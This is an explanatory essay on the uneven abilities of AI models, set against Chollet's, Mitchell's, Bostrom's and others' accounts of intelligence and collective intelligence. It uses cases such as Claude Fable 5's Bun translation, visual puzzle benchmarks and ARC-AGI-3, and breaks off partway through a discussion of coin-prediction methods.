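# Uneven intelligence in AI systems, and whether a society of AI agents is smarter than its members

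## What it means to call an AI fast, skilled or intelligent

Large language models are the artificial intelligence (AI) systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They learn from very large collections of text, and developers then train them further on problems whose answers a computer can check. By 2026 the best models wrote software and solved mathematical problems at a level few people reach, but they also failed at tasks almost anyone can do. Researchers disagree about whether this mix of abilities and failures counts as intelligence, and whether many such systems working together would be more intelligent than one alone.

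Claude Fable 5, a model Anthropic released in June 2026, showed both sides of the combination. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, the programmer Jarred Sumner (2026) describes using a pre-release version to translate Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript programs, into another programming language. The original had 535,496 lines. Sumner estimated that the job would take a small team of engineers a full year; with the model it took 11 days in May. In July, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026) reported in *An Exam for Active Observers* that Fable 5 solved three of 85 picture puzzles, such as following one rope through a tangle or counting the patches of grassland in an aerial photograph. Three human participants averaged 96.1 percent and took about half a minute per puzzle. When the researchers let the model write and run its own image-analysis code, it solved 43 of the 85, at roughly 14 minutes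 each.

Both results call for some caution. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and his estimate that the work would take a team a year was never tested. He also guided the work by reading the output and changing the instructions when something went wrong. The puzzle pictures were computer-generated, and Zhang and colleagues designed them so that no short verbal description would contain the answer.

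The failure also predates GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026 and which does much better on other visual tests, though still unevenly. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model scored 82.7 on counting, compared with 94.0 for people, and 77.0 on visual recognition, compared with 98.9, but 92.5 on mathematics problems with figures, compared with 78.7. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model scored 98 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. In the robot trials of *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), the model moved its camera to get the views it needed for its next action, which is close to the kind of repeated looking that the July puzzles required.

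Contrasts of this sort mislead when the two halves come from different systems. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, wrote in a post covered by The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* that many people judge AI by the silly mistakes of outdated free models, while others judge it by the strongest paid ones, and the two groups talk past each other. Even careful summaries can blur this distinction. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts a gold-medal score by Google's Gemini Deep Think at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad beside a clock-reading test on which the top model read 50.1 percent of dials correctly, against 90.1 percent for people. Those two results may not describe the same system, whereas the figures for Fable 5 and for Astra each do, apart from the difference between a pre-release and a released version.

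### Speed, skill and new tasks

The word "smart" runs together three properties that can come apart.

Speed is the number of steps of thought or search that a system completes per unit of time, regardless of their quality. At the peak of the Bun translation, the model produced about 1,300 lines of code a minute, but by Sumner's account none of that first draft worked. Repairing compiler errors and failed tests then took days. More steps also don't always improve the answer. Zhang and colleagues spent 31 times as much per puzzle on Fable 5's reasoning and got no gain in accuracy.

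Much of the speed at Bun came from running many copies of the model at once. According to The Decoder's *Bun ditches Zig for Rust with help from Claude Fable 5*, about 64 instances (separate running copies) worked simultaneously, for a bill of roughly $165,000. This was possible because translating 1,448 files is largely a parallel task, one that can be split among workers and done at the same time. The copies did interfere with one another, though. Two minutes into the first full run, they began issuing version-control commands that disturbed one another's unfinished work, and Sumner had to forbid those commands. Following a rope through a tangle, by contrast, is a serial task. Each step depends on the one before, so extra workers do little to shorten it. At best, a second person could start from the other end, if someone could identify it.

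Skill is how well a system performs a given task, whether its right answers come from understanding, memory or a thousand discarded attempts. A pocket calculator is fast and highly skilled at arithmetic, but it did not replace the accountant, as Metz (2026) remarks in *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate*. Skill is easiest to establish where there is a checker, meaning any procedure that can tell right answers from wrong ones. Sumner had an unusually good checker in Bun's existing test suite, which contains about a million assertions and works the same way whichever language Bun is written in. Most office work has no comparable checker.

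A system that can handle new tasks becomes good at unfamiliar things with little practice. A small child has much of this ability despite having little skill or speed, while a calculator has none. The AI researcher François Chollet bases his definition of intelligence on this ability. He defines intelligence as learning efficiency, or how much new skill a system gains from a given amount of prior knowledge and experience. His test ARC-AGI-3 consists of puzzle games without instructions, so players must work out the goal by trial and error. When Metz wrote about the test in April 2026, untrained people could solve every game, but the leading AI systems had mastered none.

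That changed within half a year. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, which runs the test, reports that Astra scored 62.7 percent with a standard harness (the software that connects a model to the game) and 99.9 percent with another. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves, while the other also preserves the model's earlier reasoning from one request to the next. So even a test of new tasks measures a model together with its working memory, and anyone who quotes one of these scores should say which harness was used.

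### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom drew related distinctions between three kinds of hypothetical systems far more capable than people. The EA Forum's *Speed superintelligence* summarises his first kind as a system that does what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. The EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* defines the second as a large number of smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many very general fields, vastly exceeds that of any existing system. The third, a quality superintelligence, is at least as fast as a human mind and thinks in a qualitatively better way.

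AISafety.info, a site that explains AI risk to newcomers, uses corporations to illustrate all three forms. Corporations come closest to the collective form. They can design every part of a smartphone, which no single person could do, because the work can be split into pieces that one person can handle. They lack the speed form because no number of employees could write an operating system in one minute. They also lack the quality form. Einstein invented general relativity, but ten thousand average physicists working together probably would not have. The physicists example is a thought experiment and proves nothing by itself, but it illustrates the claim that adding people to a group does not deepen its thinking.

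*Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to Bostrom's chapter, adds that a collective can improve by gaining members or by organising them better. The second way makes the physicists example more open to argument, because ten thousand physicists who hold a meeting are a different collective from ten thousand who divide the literature, criticise one another's drafts and keep the best ideas.

By these definitions, the Bun translation shows speed and numbers. A small team could have done the work, given the year, so it didn't require thought of a higher quality than theirs. Other cases are harder to classify because speed and quality are not always easy to distinguish. A patient person with pencil and paper could in principle carry out the steps of any computer program and reach the same answer. In practice the steps would take many lifetimes, and a difference in speed that large looks from the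 outside like a difference in quality. Bostrom's quality form also covers both great skill at known tasks and great ability to handle new ones, which the previous distinctions separate.

### The word "jagged"

The word "jagged" entered the discussion through *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a study of management consultants by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues that first appeared in September 2023. In the experiment, 758 people at the Boston Consulting Group worked with or without GPT-4, then a leading model. On tasks the model could do well, consultants who used it completed 12.2 percent more work and were 25 percent faster than those who did not. On a task beyond its abilities, the share of correct answers was 19 percentage points lower among those who used it. The researchers called the boundary between the two kinds of task a "jagged technological frontier" because tasks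 that seemed similarly difficult fell on either side of it.

Karpathy used "jagged" to describe AI models instead of the frontier. O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase*, a note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, traces "jagged intelligence" to a post of 25 July 2024, in which Karpathy described models that solve complex mathematics problems but wrongly answer which of 9.11 and 9.9 is larger. Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers behind the consultants' study, replied three minutes later with a link to the study, and Karpathy answered that he might have come across the phrase before. The shift in meaning matters because the study measured what happened to people who used an AI, while Karpathy was describing the AI itself.

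Jaggedness, which some writers call "spikiness", now usually means that a system's abilities are uneven, far above people's at some tasks and below them at others. The comparison is with human beings. In a passage that Metz quotes, Karpathy wrote that people's knowledge and problem-solving abilities are highly correlated and improve together from birth to adulthood. How far the abilities of AI models also rise together has to be measured.

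Unevenness alone does little to show whether a system is intelligent. Mollick acknowledged in April 2025 that calculators, too, are superhuman at some tasks and useless at others (quoted in Willison, 2025). He thought the newer models were different because they did a wide range of intellectual work, including work nobody had specifically trained them to do. He proposed the term "Jagged AGI" (artificial general intelligence).

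The gaps in what AI can do also change over time. A few months after the summer of 2025, a software engineer needed to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away, and leading chatbots told him to walk. But Metz adds that many of the weaknesses people pointed out in 2024 and early 2025 have since gone. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, published in November, Mollick (2026) no longer finds the jaggedness in simple errors. He asked a new Anthropic model to rebuild a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but joyless, and its readings of the poems took no account of what Auden had written about them. The model had not noticed these faults, though each took only minutes to fix once Mollick pointed it out. Faults of taste like these are hard to score, and a benchmark that scores only what a computer can check will miss them.

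### Three standards for a group

Someone who calls a group smarter may be comparing it with its average member or its best one. A group of AI agents, which are models that carry out a task in many steps with some independence, can also be compared with a single agent that gets the same total computation.

Suppose Ruth, Tom and Ines answer ten yes-or-no questions and settle each one by majority vote.

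| | Questions answered correctly | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 1 to 9 | 9 |
| Tom | 1 to 5, and 10 | 6 |
| Ines | 3 to 8 | 6 |
| Majority vote | 1 to 8 | 8 |

The average member scores 7, so the group beats its average, but it does not beat Ruth, who is right on question 9 and is outvoted by the other two. An outsider who doesn't know which of the three is best does better to follow the vote than to pick a member at random, which would yield 7 on average, but one who knows that Ruth is best should ask her. Under the best-member standard, a group counts as smarter only if it outperforms its best member working alone. This is therefore the stricter test, and the more natural one for the claim that combining the members adds intelligence.

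With AI agents even that standard can be too easy. Nobody can triple Ruth's capacity to think, but a developer can spend the money that three agents would cost on one, which then works longer, checks its answers or tries each question several times. Comparing the group with a single agent on the same budget helps show whether the gain came from the group or merely from the extra computation. Equal budgets don't account for time, however. If all 64 instances at Bun ran for the full 11 days, they used 704 instance-days, and a single instance at the same pace would have needed almost two years. Few companies would have waited that long, even for equally good code. A group can therefore be well worth having for the time it saves, even if it is no smarter than one of its members.

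### How the two questions connect

The first question is whether a jagged AI has general intelligence with gaps or a collection of fast and narrow skills. The second is whether a group of people or AI agents can be more intelligent than its best member. The first bears on the second because what a group can do depends partly on whether its members have different strengths. Tom is a weaker player than Ruth, but he knows the answer to question 10 and she does not. If the group could tell when to listen to him, it would score 10. Three copies of Ruth that gave the same answers would score 9 however they voted.

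Present models show some of Tom's usefulness. Of the six models that Zhang and colleagues tested without tools, the best solved 9 of the 85 puzzles, but the six tended to succeed on different ones. Adding up the best score any model got on each of the 17 kinds of puzzle gives 16. Some of that gain must be luck, because there were only five puzzles of each kind, and achieving it would have required knowing in advance which model to ask. In *Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026), a set of 235 problems that people find easy, none of the 38 models tested came first on every task. But *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), which tested visual reasoning in 24 models, found that on tasks that five or more of them failed, a median of 80 percent of the failures had the same cause. Models from different companies may therefore differ less than one would expect, and adding more of them to a vote would then help less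 than their number suggests.

Copies of one model have the same strengths and gaps, but they can still catch errors in one another's work. In the Bun translation, Sumner assigned at least two reviewers to every piece of new code. Each reviewer was another instance of Claude that saw only the changed lines and was told to assume they were wrong. The reviewers caught memory errors in code that had compiled cleanly and looked plausible. They had the same abilities as the instance that wrote the code, but different information and a different job. A single instance with the same budget, starting fresh for each review, might have found the same errors.

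## The view that AI has skill and speed but little general intelligence

Some researchers accept everything AI systems have achieved but doubt that the systems have much general intelligence. They think a system can become very good at a task without being good at learning, and that today's models owe most of their skill to enormous amounts of practice. They can still grant that the models have some intelligence. François Chollet, who stated the view most precisely, designed his first ARC-AGI test as a minimal test of intelligence. In a 2025 post that Willison reproduces, he wrote that a system that passes it has some ability to handle unfamiliar problems, but that passing reveals little about how close the system is to human intelligence.

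### Why skill can mislead

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, compares a person who plays chess well with a program that does. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it using abilities that would also be useful for many other things. Chess skill is therefore a fair sign of intelligence in a person, but a poor one in a machine built for chess, because on Chollet's account the intelligence involved is that of the engineers. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but neither the program nor what its builders had learned was of use beyond similar board games.

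Developers can also "buy" skill, as Chollet puts it, with unlimited practice. His extreme example is a program that stores every situation it meets and, in a new one, repeats what worked in the most similar stored one. With enough stored situations, it could play any video game well, although it barely generalises. OpenAI Five, which beat top human players at the video game Dota 2, had trained on 45,000 years of play. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of the public gaining access to it, players well below champion level had found reliable ways to beat it.

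Chollet's textbook, *Deep Learning with Python*, extends this criticism to the technology behind language models. It describes a trained model as a curve fitted to a very large dataset and frozen when training ends, so that the model can only retrieve what the curve contains. This description suits a model that answers at once better than one that tries something, reads the error message and tries again, as Fable 5 did with Bun.

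### Chollet's formula

Chollet also gives a formula for learning efficiency. For a single task, it comes down to this:

intelligence = skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

He measures the last three quantities with algorithmic information theory, in which the amount of information in something is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Suppose the shortest program that plays a certain card game well is 1,000 bits long.

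Skill is the average score of the playing method the learner ends up with. Chollet treats this method as separate from the learner that produced it, as an essay is separate from its writer.

Priors measure how much the learner's starting knowledge helps with the task, so irrelevant knowledge adds almost nothing. If turning a beginner's general knowledge of cards into the 1,000-bit winning program takes 600 more bits, that knowledge covers the other 400, and the priors are 0.4.

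Experience is the relevant information that practice offers and the learner does not yet have. A game that offers 40 new bits adds 0.04 to the total. A fast learner may get everything out of the first ten rounds of practice, so further rounds add nothing, while all 100 rounds count for a slow learner who needs them.

Generalisation difficulty measures how far a test goes beyond what the learner had to go on. It is the fraction of the winning program still missing after combining the learner's starting knowledge with the simplest method that would have handled the practice games perfectly. If 200 bits of a 1,000-bit program are missing, the difficulty is 0.2. If nothing is missing, the test requires no generalisation.

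Now let Nadia and Paul learn the game from the same starting knowledge. Nadia plays well after ten games. Paul reaches the same level after 1,000, which contain nothing that Nadia's ten did not, but he absorbs so little from each that the next has almost as much left to teach him. A program comes with the winning method already installed. Counting the skill they all reach as 1 gives these results:

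| | Nadia | Paul | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice games | 10 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Priors | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Experience | 0.4 | 40 | 0 |
| Generalisation difficulty | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Result | 0.25 | 0.005 | 0 |

Nadia's result is about 50 times Paul's, rather than 100 times, because the formula divides by a total that includes the card knowledge they shared. The program plays as well as either of them but scores zero.

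The calculation does not include time. If Paul were a machine that finished his 1,000 games in a second while Nadia needed a weekend, he would still score 0.005. Chollet says one could add time, computation, energy or risk to the measure, but he leaves them out. His full formula also averages over many tasks, weights each by how much people value it, and gives a lower score to a learner who reaches the required skill only some of the time.

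### Measuring it in practice

Nobody can calculate these numbers for a real system, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program that does a job. Chollet concedes that measuring priors in full is impractical, and he recommends comparing only systems with similar priors. His original ARC puzzles therefore rely on knowledge that he thinks people are born with or acquire very early, such as knowing that objects persist and how to add small numbers. In each puzzle, the solver sees about three worked examples of a pattern on a coloured grid and has to apply it to a new grid.

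Later work replaced the formula with quantities that are easier to count. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) uses the number of moves a player needs to solve a game it has not seen before. This allows a direct comparison between people and machines, but the score does not include the computation a machine does between moves. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, found that systems with similar accuracy on ARC puzzles differed more than a thousandfold in efficiency, and took this as support for Chollet. But the survey compared cost with performance, and Chollet's formula does not include cost.

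*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a definition tied so closely to one kind of abstract puzzle may end up measuring aptitude for those puzzles. A speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a paper written partly as a dialogue, likes Chollet's definition but doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to it. Chollet would probably not object, since he wrote in 2019 that many definitions could be valid and that his was meant to be useful to researchers.

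When the best models were still scoring below 1 percent on ARC-AGI-3, he also said that any rapid rise would be real progress towards general intelligence, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. GPT-6 Astra's score in September was such a rise. Anyone who accepts this test of his view should now think somewhat better of the models' ability to learn, even if long computation between moves explains part of the gain.

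### How much practice the models need

The strongest evidence for the view is the amount of data used to train a model. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The sample efficiency black hole* estimates that a person who hears and reads 2,000 words an hour takes in about 200 million by adulthood. Developers train leading models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), which is at least 50,000 times as much. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. Even if the teenager's previous 16 years all count as practice, Waymo's and Tesla's self-driving systems needed at least a thousand times more.

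The usual reply is that the comparison is unfair because evolution had billions of years to prepare the human brain. But the human genome holds only about three gigabytes, while a leading model takes up terabytes, so the genome has no room for a comparable store of knowledge. Evolution may instead have found good ways of learning. The comparison would still be fair by Chollet's standard, because he counts inborn ways of learning as part of intelligence and excludes only inborn knowledge.

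Making the models bigger would not close the gap either. According to the published formulas relating a model's performance to its size and training data, even an infinitely large model would still need about a tenth as much data to get the same result.

The comparison of word counts still overstates the case. Chollet's formula counts only information relevant to the task, and most of what a model reads is irrelevant to any one task. The same reading also gives the model some skill in law, medicine and dozens of programming languages, which no single person has. A better comparison is how much teaching a trained model and an educated person each need to learn one more skill, and the model still needs much more. An educated person can learn another programming language without a hundred teachers. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast, AI companies pay hundreds of specialists per skill to write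 examples and marking schemes, even for work as ordinary as tidying up Word documents, and a model in training may attempt a single problem thousands of times.

None of this makes the models less useful. Their developers pay for training once and spread the cost over billions of sessions, so a model that learns very inefficiently can still be cheap to use.

### Mitchell's altered problems

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, looks at what happens when someone changes a problem slightly. One of her examples in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* comes from researchers at Apple, who added irrelevant details to school arithmetic problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are rather small. How many does he have? The answer is 190, because the small kiwis still count, but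 subtracting them gives 185. Every model the researchers tested did substantially worse on such versions than on the originals.

Mitchell argues that people who are good at one problem are often good at similar ones. If adding a remark about the size of the fruit makes a model get a problem wrong, its score on the original problems overstated its ability. In Chollet's formula, the altered problem has almost no generalisation difficulty for someone who understands the arithmetic.

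Mitchell gives several reasons why a test score can overstate an AI system's ability. The system may have seen the questions before. GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems published before 2021, when its training data ended, and much worse on later ones. A system can also be right for the wrong reason. One that classified photographs of skin lesions was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph included a ruler, because photographs of malignant lesions more often included one.

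Psychologists who study babies and animals have long used control experiments to catch such errors. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Mitchell proposes adapting their methods to AI. The conversation covers a horse in the early 1900s that appeared to do arithmetic but was reacting to small movements by its questioners. Mitchell calls AI an "alien intelligence" that works by non-human means. Chollet thinks the models learn inefficiently, whereas Mitchell thinks nobody yet has good enough tests to know what they have learned.

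Numbers in school problems nearly always matter, so a reader who expects this may subtract the five kiwis without being confused about arithmetic. The experiment would need to rule out this explanation for the kiwi result. Giving the same altered problems to people would show how much of the drop is specific to AI.

Mitchell writes that such failures have persisted as the systems have progressed. The Apple test cannot establish this for 2026 models, because it covered models from 2025 or earlier, and Metz found that many of the weaknesses known at that time have since disappeared. A fair retest would need new alterations, since the training data of newer models may include the kiwi example. The failures of 2026 models described earlier are of a different kind, as Fable 5 did badly on the picture puzzles in their original form. So there is good evidence that current models have large gaps,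 but the Apple result is weak evidence that an irrelevant remark still causes them to make mistakes.

### Intelligence as a ball that gets rounder

Chollet has since added a claim about how far intelligence can increase. In a passage quoted in Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. If so, each tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence, without limit.

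Chollet argues that intelligence is a conversion ratio with an upper bound, in posts from March 2026 that Noahpinion's *What will more intelligence actually do for us?* quotes at length. He compares raising it to making a ball rounder, because once the ball is nearly round, further work makes little difference. He thinks smart people are close to the bound but not quite at it. He says machines will also have greater speed, unlimited working memory and perfect recall, but he counts these as separate from intelligence and thinks people can mostly get them from tools.

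A guessing game shows why there might be a bound. Someone thinks of a whole number from 1 to 1,000, and you may ask only yes-or-no questions. A player who asks "Is it 1?", "Is it 2?" and so on may need 999 questions, while one who always asks whether the number is in the upper half of the remaining range needs at most ten. Even a far more powerful mind could not guarantee finding the number in fewer, because no question is certain to rule out more than half of the possibilities. A learner is limited by how much information the evidence contains, and a perfect learner would waste none of it.

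The argument does not show how far below the bound people are. One can also agree with Chollet that intelligence is unlike the height of a tower, yet reject his comparison with the roundness of a ball. For example, *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, on the companion site to the superintelligence warning *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, grants that intelligence is not a single quantity but maintains that there are levels AI has not reached.

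### What a notebook cannot do

In *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, the programmer and essayist Alex Towell objects that tools do not enlarge working memory, which is what a person can keep in mind and think about at one moment. Towell writes that a notebook can store 500 facts, but its owner still has to think about them about seven at a time and will miss any pattern that requires considering many of them together.

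Such patterns exist. For example, a lamp could be connected to 20 switches and light up whenever an odd number of them are on. Someone who flips the switches at random and compares any seven with the lamp will find no connection, however many results they record. Someone who thinks of counting the switches that are on can confirm the rule from the same results in a few minutes with pencil and paper. The results are therefore enough to test the idea, but they don't supply it. Some patterns also have longer rules than "odd or even".

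Towell's example is AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Thousands of parts of a protein influence one another at once, and researchers with supercomputers had worked on the problem for decades without solving it. But AlphaFold is itself a tool that people built, so Chollet could cite it in support of his view. It is also a specialised program, and its success does not show that it learns efficiently. Still, people who use AlphaFold get the answer without being able to follow how the system arrived at it. This supports Towell, because having a tool that solves a problem is different from being able to think the problem through.

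Chollet's 2019 definition of intelligence, which he said included memory, raises a further difficulty for his view. If a larger working memory lets a learner notice a pattern after ten examples instead of a thousand, it raises learning efficiency, which is what he means by intelligence. He can treat working memory as a separate advantage only where it saves time or effort without changing the learning. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers is one such case, because a person can do it on paper one digit at a time. Towell suggests climate modelling and drug design as problems where working memory does more than save time or effort, but he does not measure how many important problems are like this.

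### How close people are to the bound

The two posts that Noahpinion quotes contain no argument that people are near the bound. People learn from far less data than machines do, which places them closer to the bound than machines, but they could still be far from it.

Noahpinion finds the idea plausible for different reasons. Some of the world is too random to predict. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect that AI will not forecast elections meaningfully better than trained people, because much of the error comes from chance. In chaotic systems, a tiny error in measuring the present grows until prediction fails, no matter who is predicting. These are good reasons to expect little from greater intelligence at certain tasks, but they do not apply to mathematics, where chance plays no such part. The same essay begins with an AI model disproving a conjecture that had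 been open for 87 years. Chollet could answer that the model searched faster than people but did not learn better. To support his claim about the bound, he would then have to show that a better learner could not have found the disproof sooner.

Differences between people are also a problem. If two students start with the same small amount of knowledge and one needs a tenth of the practice the other needs, the slower student has at most about a tenth of the possible efficiency. Chollet avoids this problem by speaking only of smart people, but there is no reason to assume that the best learners alive are close to the best possible.

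In 2019 he was more cautious. He saw no reason in principle to treat human efficiency as an upper limit, and he thought people might build systems that generalise better than they do. The same paper describes a puzzle in which people connect points on a map. They find nearly the shortest route when there are few points, but when asked for the longest route they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. He thought this was because finding a short route resembles the navigation that human brains evolved for. If so, people may be close to the bound at tasks like those their ancestors faced and far from it at others. The claim could be checked wherever someone can calculate what a perfect learner would do, as in the guessing game, but nobody knows how to calculate that for learning physics or running a company.

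## Whether any mind is general

Asking whether AI has general intelligence with gaps assumes that some minds are general, and the usual example is the human mind. Several researchers reject this example because they think the human mind is itself a collection of specialised abilities, with gaps that people seldom notice. Others think generality is real and comes in degrees, so a mind can be very general and still be bad at many things.

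### The no-free-lunch theorem

Two years before publishing his formula, François Chollet wrote an essay against the idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which an AI slightly smarter than people repeatedly improves itself until it far surpasses them. *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), which Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes much of the essay. Chollet claimed that there is no such thing as "general" intelligence, and that the no-free-lunch theorem proves it.

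David Wolpert and William Macready published the theorem in 1997. In Chollet's version, no problem-solving method can beat random chance across all possible problems. Suppose a player sees two coin flips and guesses the third. The first two flips can come up four ways, and each can be followed by heads or tails, which makes eight possible sequences. Whatever the player guesses after a given pair of flips, the guess is right in one sequence and wrong in the other. Any rule for guessing is therefore right in exactly four of the eight sequences.

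Chollet concluded that intelligence makes sense only in relation to a particular kind of problem. He wrote that an octopus is specialised in being an octopus, and a human in being human. He doubted that a new human brain placed in an octopus's body on the sea floor would learn to use eight limbs or survive for more than a few days. The human brain comes prepared for hands that grab and eyes in a moving head, and he thought humans relied on these built-in expectations when they first learned to control their bodies.

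### One AI for proteins and another for laundry

The same theorem appears in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, February 2026), which the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun co-wrote. The paper argues that the usual reasons for calling people general are circular, because they are lists of things that people do, such as planning, walking, recognising objects, thinking abstractly and training for jobs from medicine to plumbing. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, yet ordinary computer programs play far better, and many animals have abilities that people lack. Chess feels harder than walking because people evolved to walk but never needed chess to survive.

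Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that limited energy favours specialization. A machine with a fixed supply has to divide it among its tasks, and as the number of tasks grows without limit, the share for each falls towards zero. A system that concentrates on a few tasks should therefore do better at those. They would use separate AIs for tasks as different as protein folding and doing laundry.

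The resource argument is stronger than the theorem because it concerns real machines, but it depends on how much the tasks have in common. Practice at one task may help with another, so that a generalist gains some of its skill without extra practice. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several related tasks can help, and that it can also hurt when the tasks compete for the same capacity. Only measurement can settle which effect is larger. Their prediction is also hard to refute. They expect a generalist to lose to a specialist unless the generalist develops specialised parts of its own, as some models do by sending each query to a different subset of their parameters. If a generalist won, they could explain the result by saying that it had developed such parts.

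Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing general intelligence with a goal called Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence. A system with this ability could learn to outdo people at any task people can do, and to do useful tasks that people cannot. They would measure progress by how fast a system learns new skills. They consider this close to Chollet's definition, but the two measures can rank learners differently because his formula for learning efficiency omits time. If Paul from the card-game example played his 1,000 games in a second, he would learn faster than Nadia but still be the less efficient learner. Goldfeder and colleagues mention both speed and efficiency, but do not say which should take priority in such a case.

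They also leave open which tasks count as useful. They fault other definitions, including OpenAI's, for giving no clear way to measure progress, but their own has a similar problem until someone lists the tasks. A system that met their standard could learn to surpass people at anything people do, and most readers would call such a system general.

### Strange and savant systems

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) object to the idea that AI moves along a single line, from narrow to as general as people and then to superhuman. They build on the work of Susan Schneider, who calls today's chatbots "savant" systems because they far exceed people in some ways and fall short in others, such as counting. To match an ordinary person exactly, a savant system would have to get worse at what it does best. Schneider warns that anyone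 who expects AI to behave just like a person before it becomes superhuman may miss the change.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI a "strange intelligence", a term that covers both its jaggedness and the unfamiliar ways it reaches answers. In their view, ranking such a system against a person on one scale requires an arbitrary decision about how much each ability counts.

In the visual tests by Rasheed and colleagues, whether GPT-6 Astra or people score higher overall depends on how much weight each test gets. The model did worse than people on counting and recognition but better on mathematics problems with figures. If all three count equally, people average 90.5 and the model averages 84.1. If mathematics gets more than about 55 percent of the weight and the other two share the rest equally, the model has the higher average.

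A system that beats another at every task ranks higher however the tasks are weighted, so the weights matter only when each system is better at something. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that chess programs are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure, so their argument rules out an exact score but still allows many rough comparisons. Their argument also depends on how closely abilities go together. If a system that was good at one thing were nearly always good at the rest, a single score would leave out little information.

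Researchers can alter a photograph in ways nobody can see and make an image-recognition system mislabel it. In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that the systems were responding consistently to features of the picture that people cannot see. Some critics had taken the errors as proof that such systems never learn what the objects are, but people fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes from this that they lack general intelligence. Neither a single bizarre failure nor a high IQ score is enough to establish how broadly intelligent a system is.

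By this reasoning, Fable 5's trouble with the picture puzzles revealed a blind spot but did not make it any worse at programming. The size of a blind spot matters too, though. There were 17 kinds of puzzle, and a model that cannot follow a line or count patches in a picture will probably also struggle with maps and wiring diagrams. Chilson and Schwitzgebel define generality as success across a broad range of goals and environments, so many related failures count against a model's generality.

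### Jobs made for people

*Humans Are Spiky (In an LLM World)*, an online forum post, offers another reason why people look general. It argues that for most of history people were the only workers available, so employers grouped tasks that one person could do into a single job. A hotel receptionist, for example, answers the phone, checks passports, sometimes carries a suitcase and notices when a guest looks ill. An AI model that handles the bookings perfectly still cannot do the whole job, so it looks narrow.

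The author expects AI agents to outnumber people soon. Employers would then do better to design jobs around the agents, and people might be the ones with odd gaps. For example, few people could do a job that required reading 3,000 pages before each phone call. The ability to learn from little practice would also matter less, because a developer could train a system once on a standard set of tools and copy it wherever needed.

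A reader replied that some differences do not depend on how work is organised. Small groups of people have survived in the wild without modern civilisation, whereas AI models depend on people to keep them running. Even with robot bodies, AI models could not build a one-gigawatt power plant without people, who can build one without AI. The author conceded some difference in generality, but noted that people have had millennia to develop tools and institutions that suit them, while AI agents had had perhaps two years. The author thought that better supporting software could greatly reduce many of the agents' failings, such as poor vision and repeating steps that do not work.

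Two results partly support the author. Fable 5 solved many more of the picture puzzles when it could write its own image-analysis code, and Astra scored much higher on ARC-AGI-3 with software that preserved its earlier reasoning. Some of the apparent lack of ability was therefore a poor fit between the model and its tools. But Fable 5 still failed on almost half of the puzzles, while people with no tools solved nearly all of them. The way jobs are designed explains some of the apparent difference in generality. The power plant example is still a good objection, because the finished plant has to work whoever builds it.

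### Four ways to predict a coin

Yudkowsky agrees with Chollet that no method does well in every conceivable world, but he argues that some do well in many more kinds of world than others. In MIRI's reply, he compares four ways of predicting a series of flips from a coin that may be biased or may follow a pattern.

The simplest method is to give heads a probability of 0.73 every time. If the coin lands heads 73 percent of the time, no other method predicts better, but with any other coin this method never improves.

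The second is Laplace's rule of succession. After M heads and N tails, it sets the probability that the next flip is heads at

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

After seven heads and three tails, the rule gives 8/12, or about 0.67. After 73 heads and 27 tails, it gives 74/102, or about 0.73, matching the fixed guess. For a coin that lands heads 7 percent of the time, the rule would give about 0.08 after a typical hundred flips, while the fixed guess would still be 0.73. The added 1 and 2 come from assuming at the start that every possible bias is equally likely. They have the same effect as having already seen one head and one tail, so a few flips can't push the estimate to 0 or 1.

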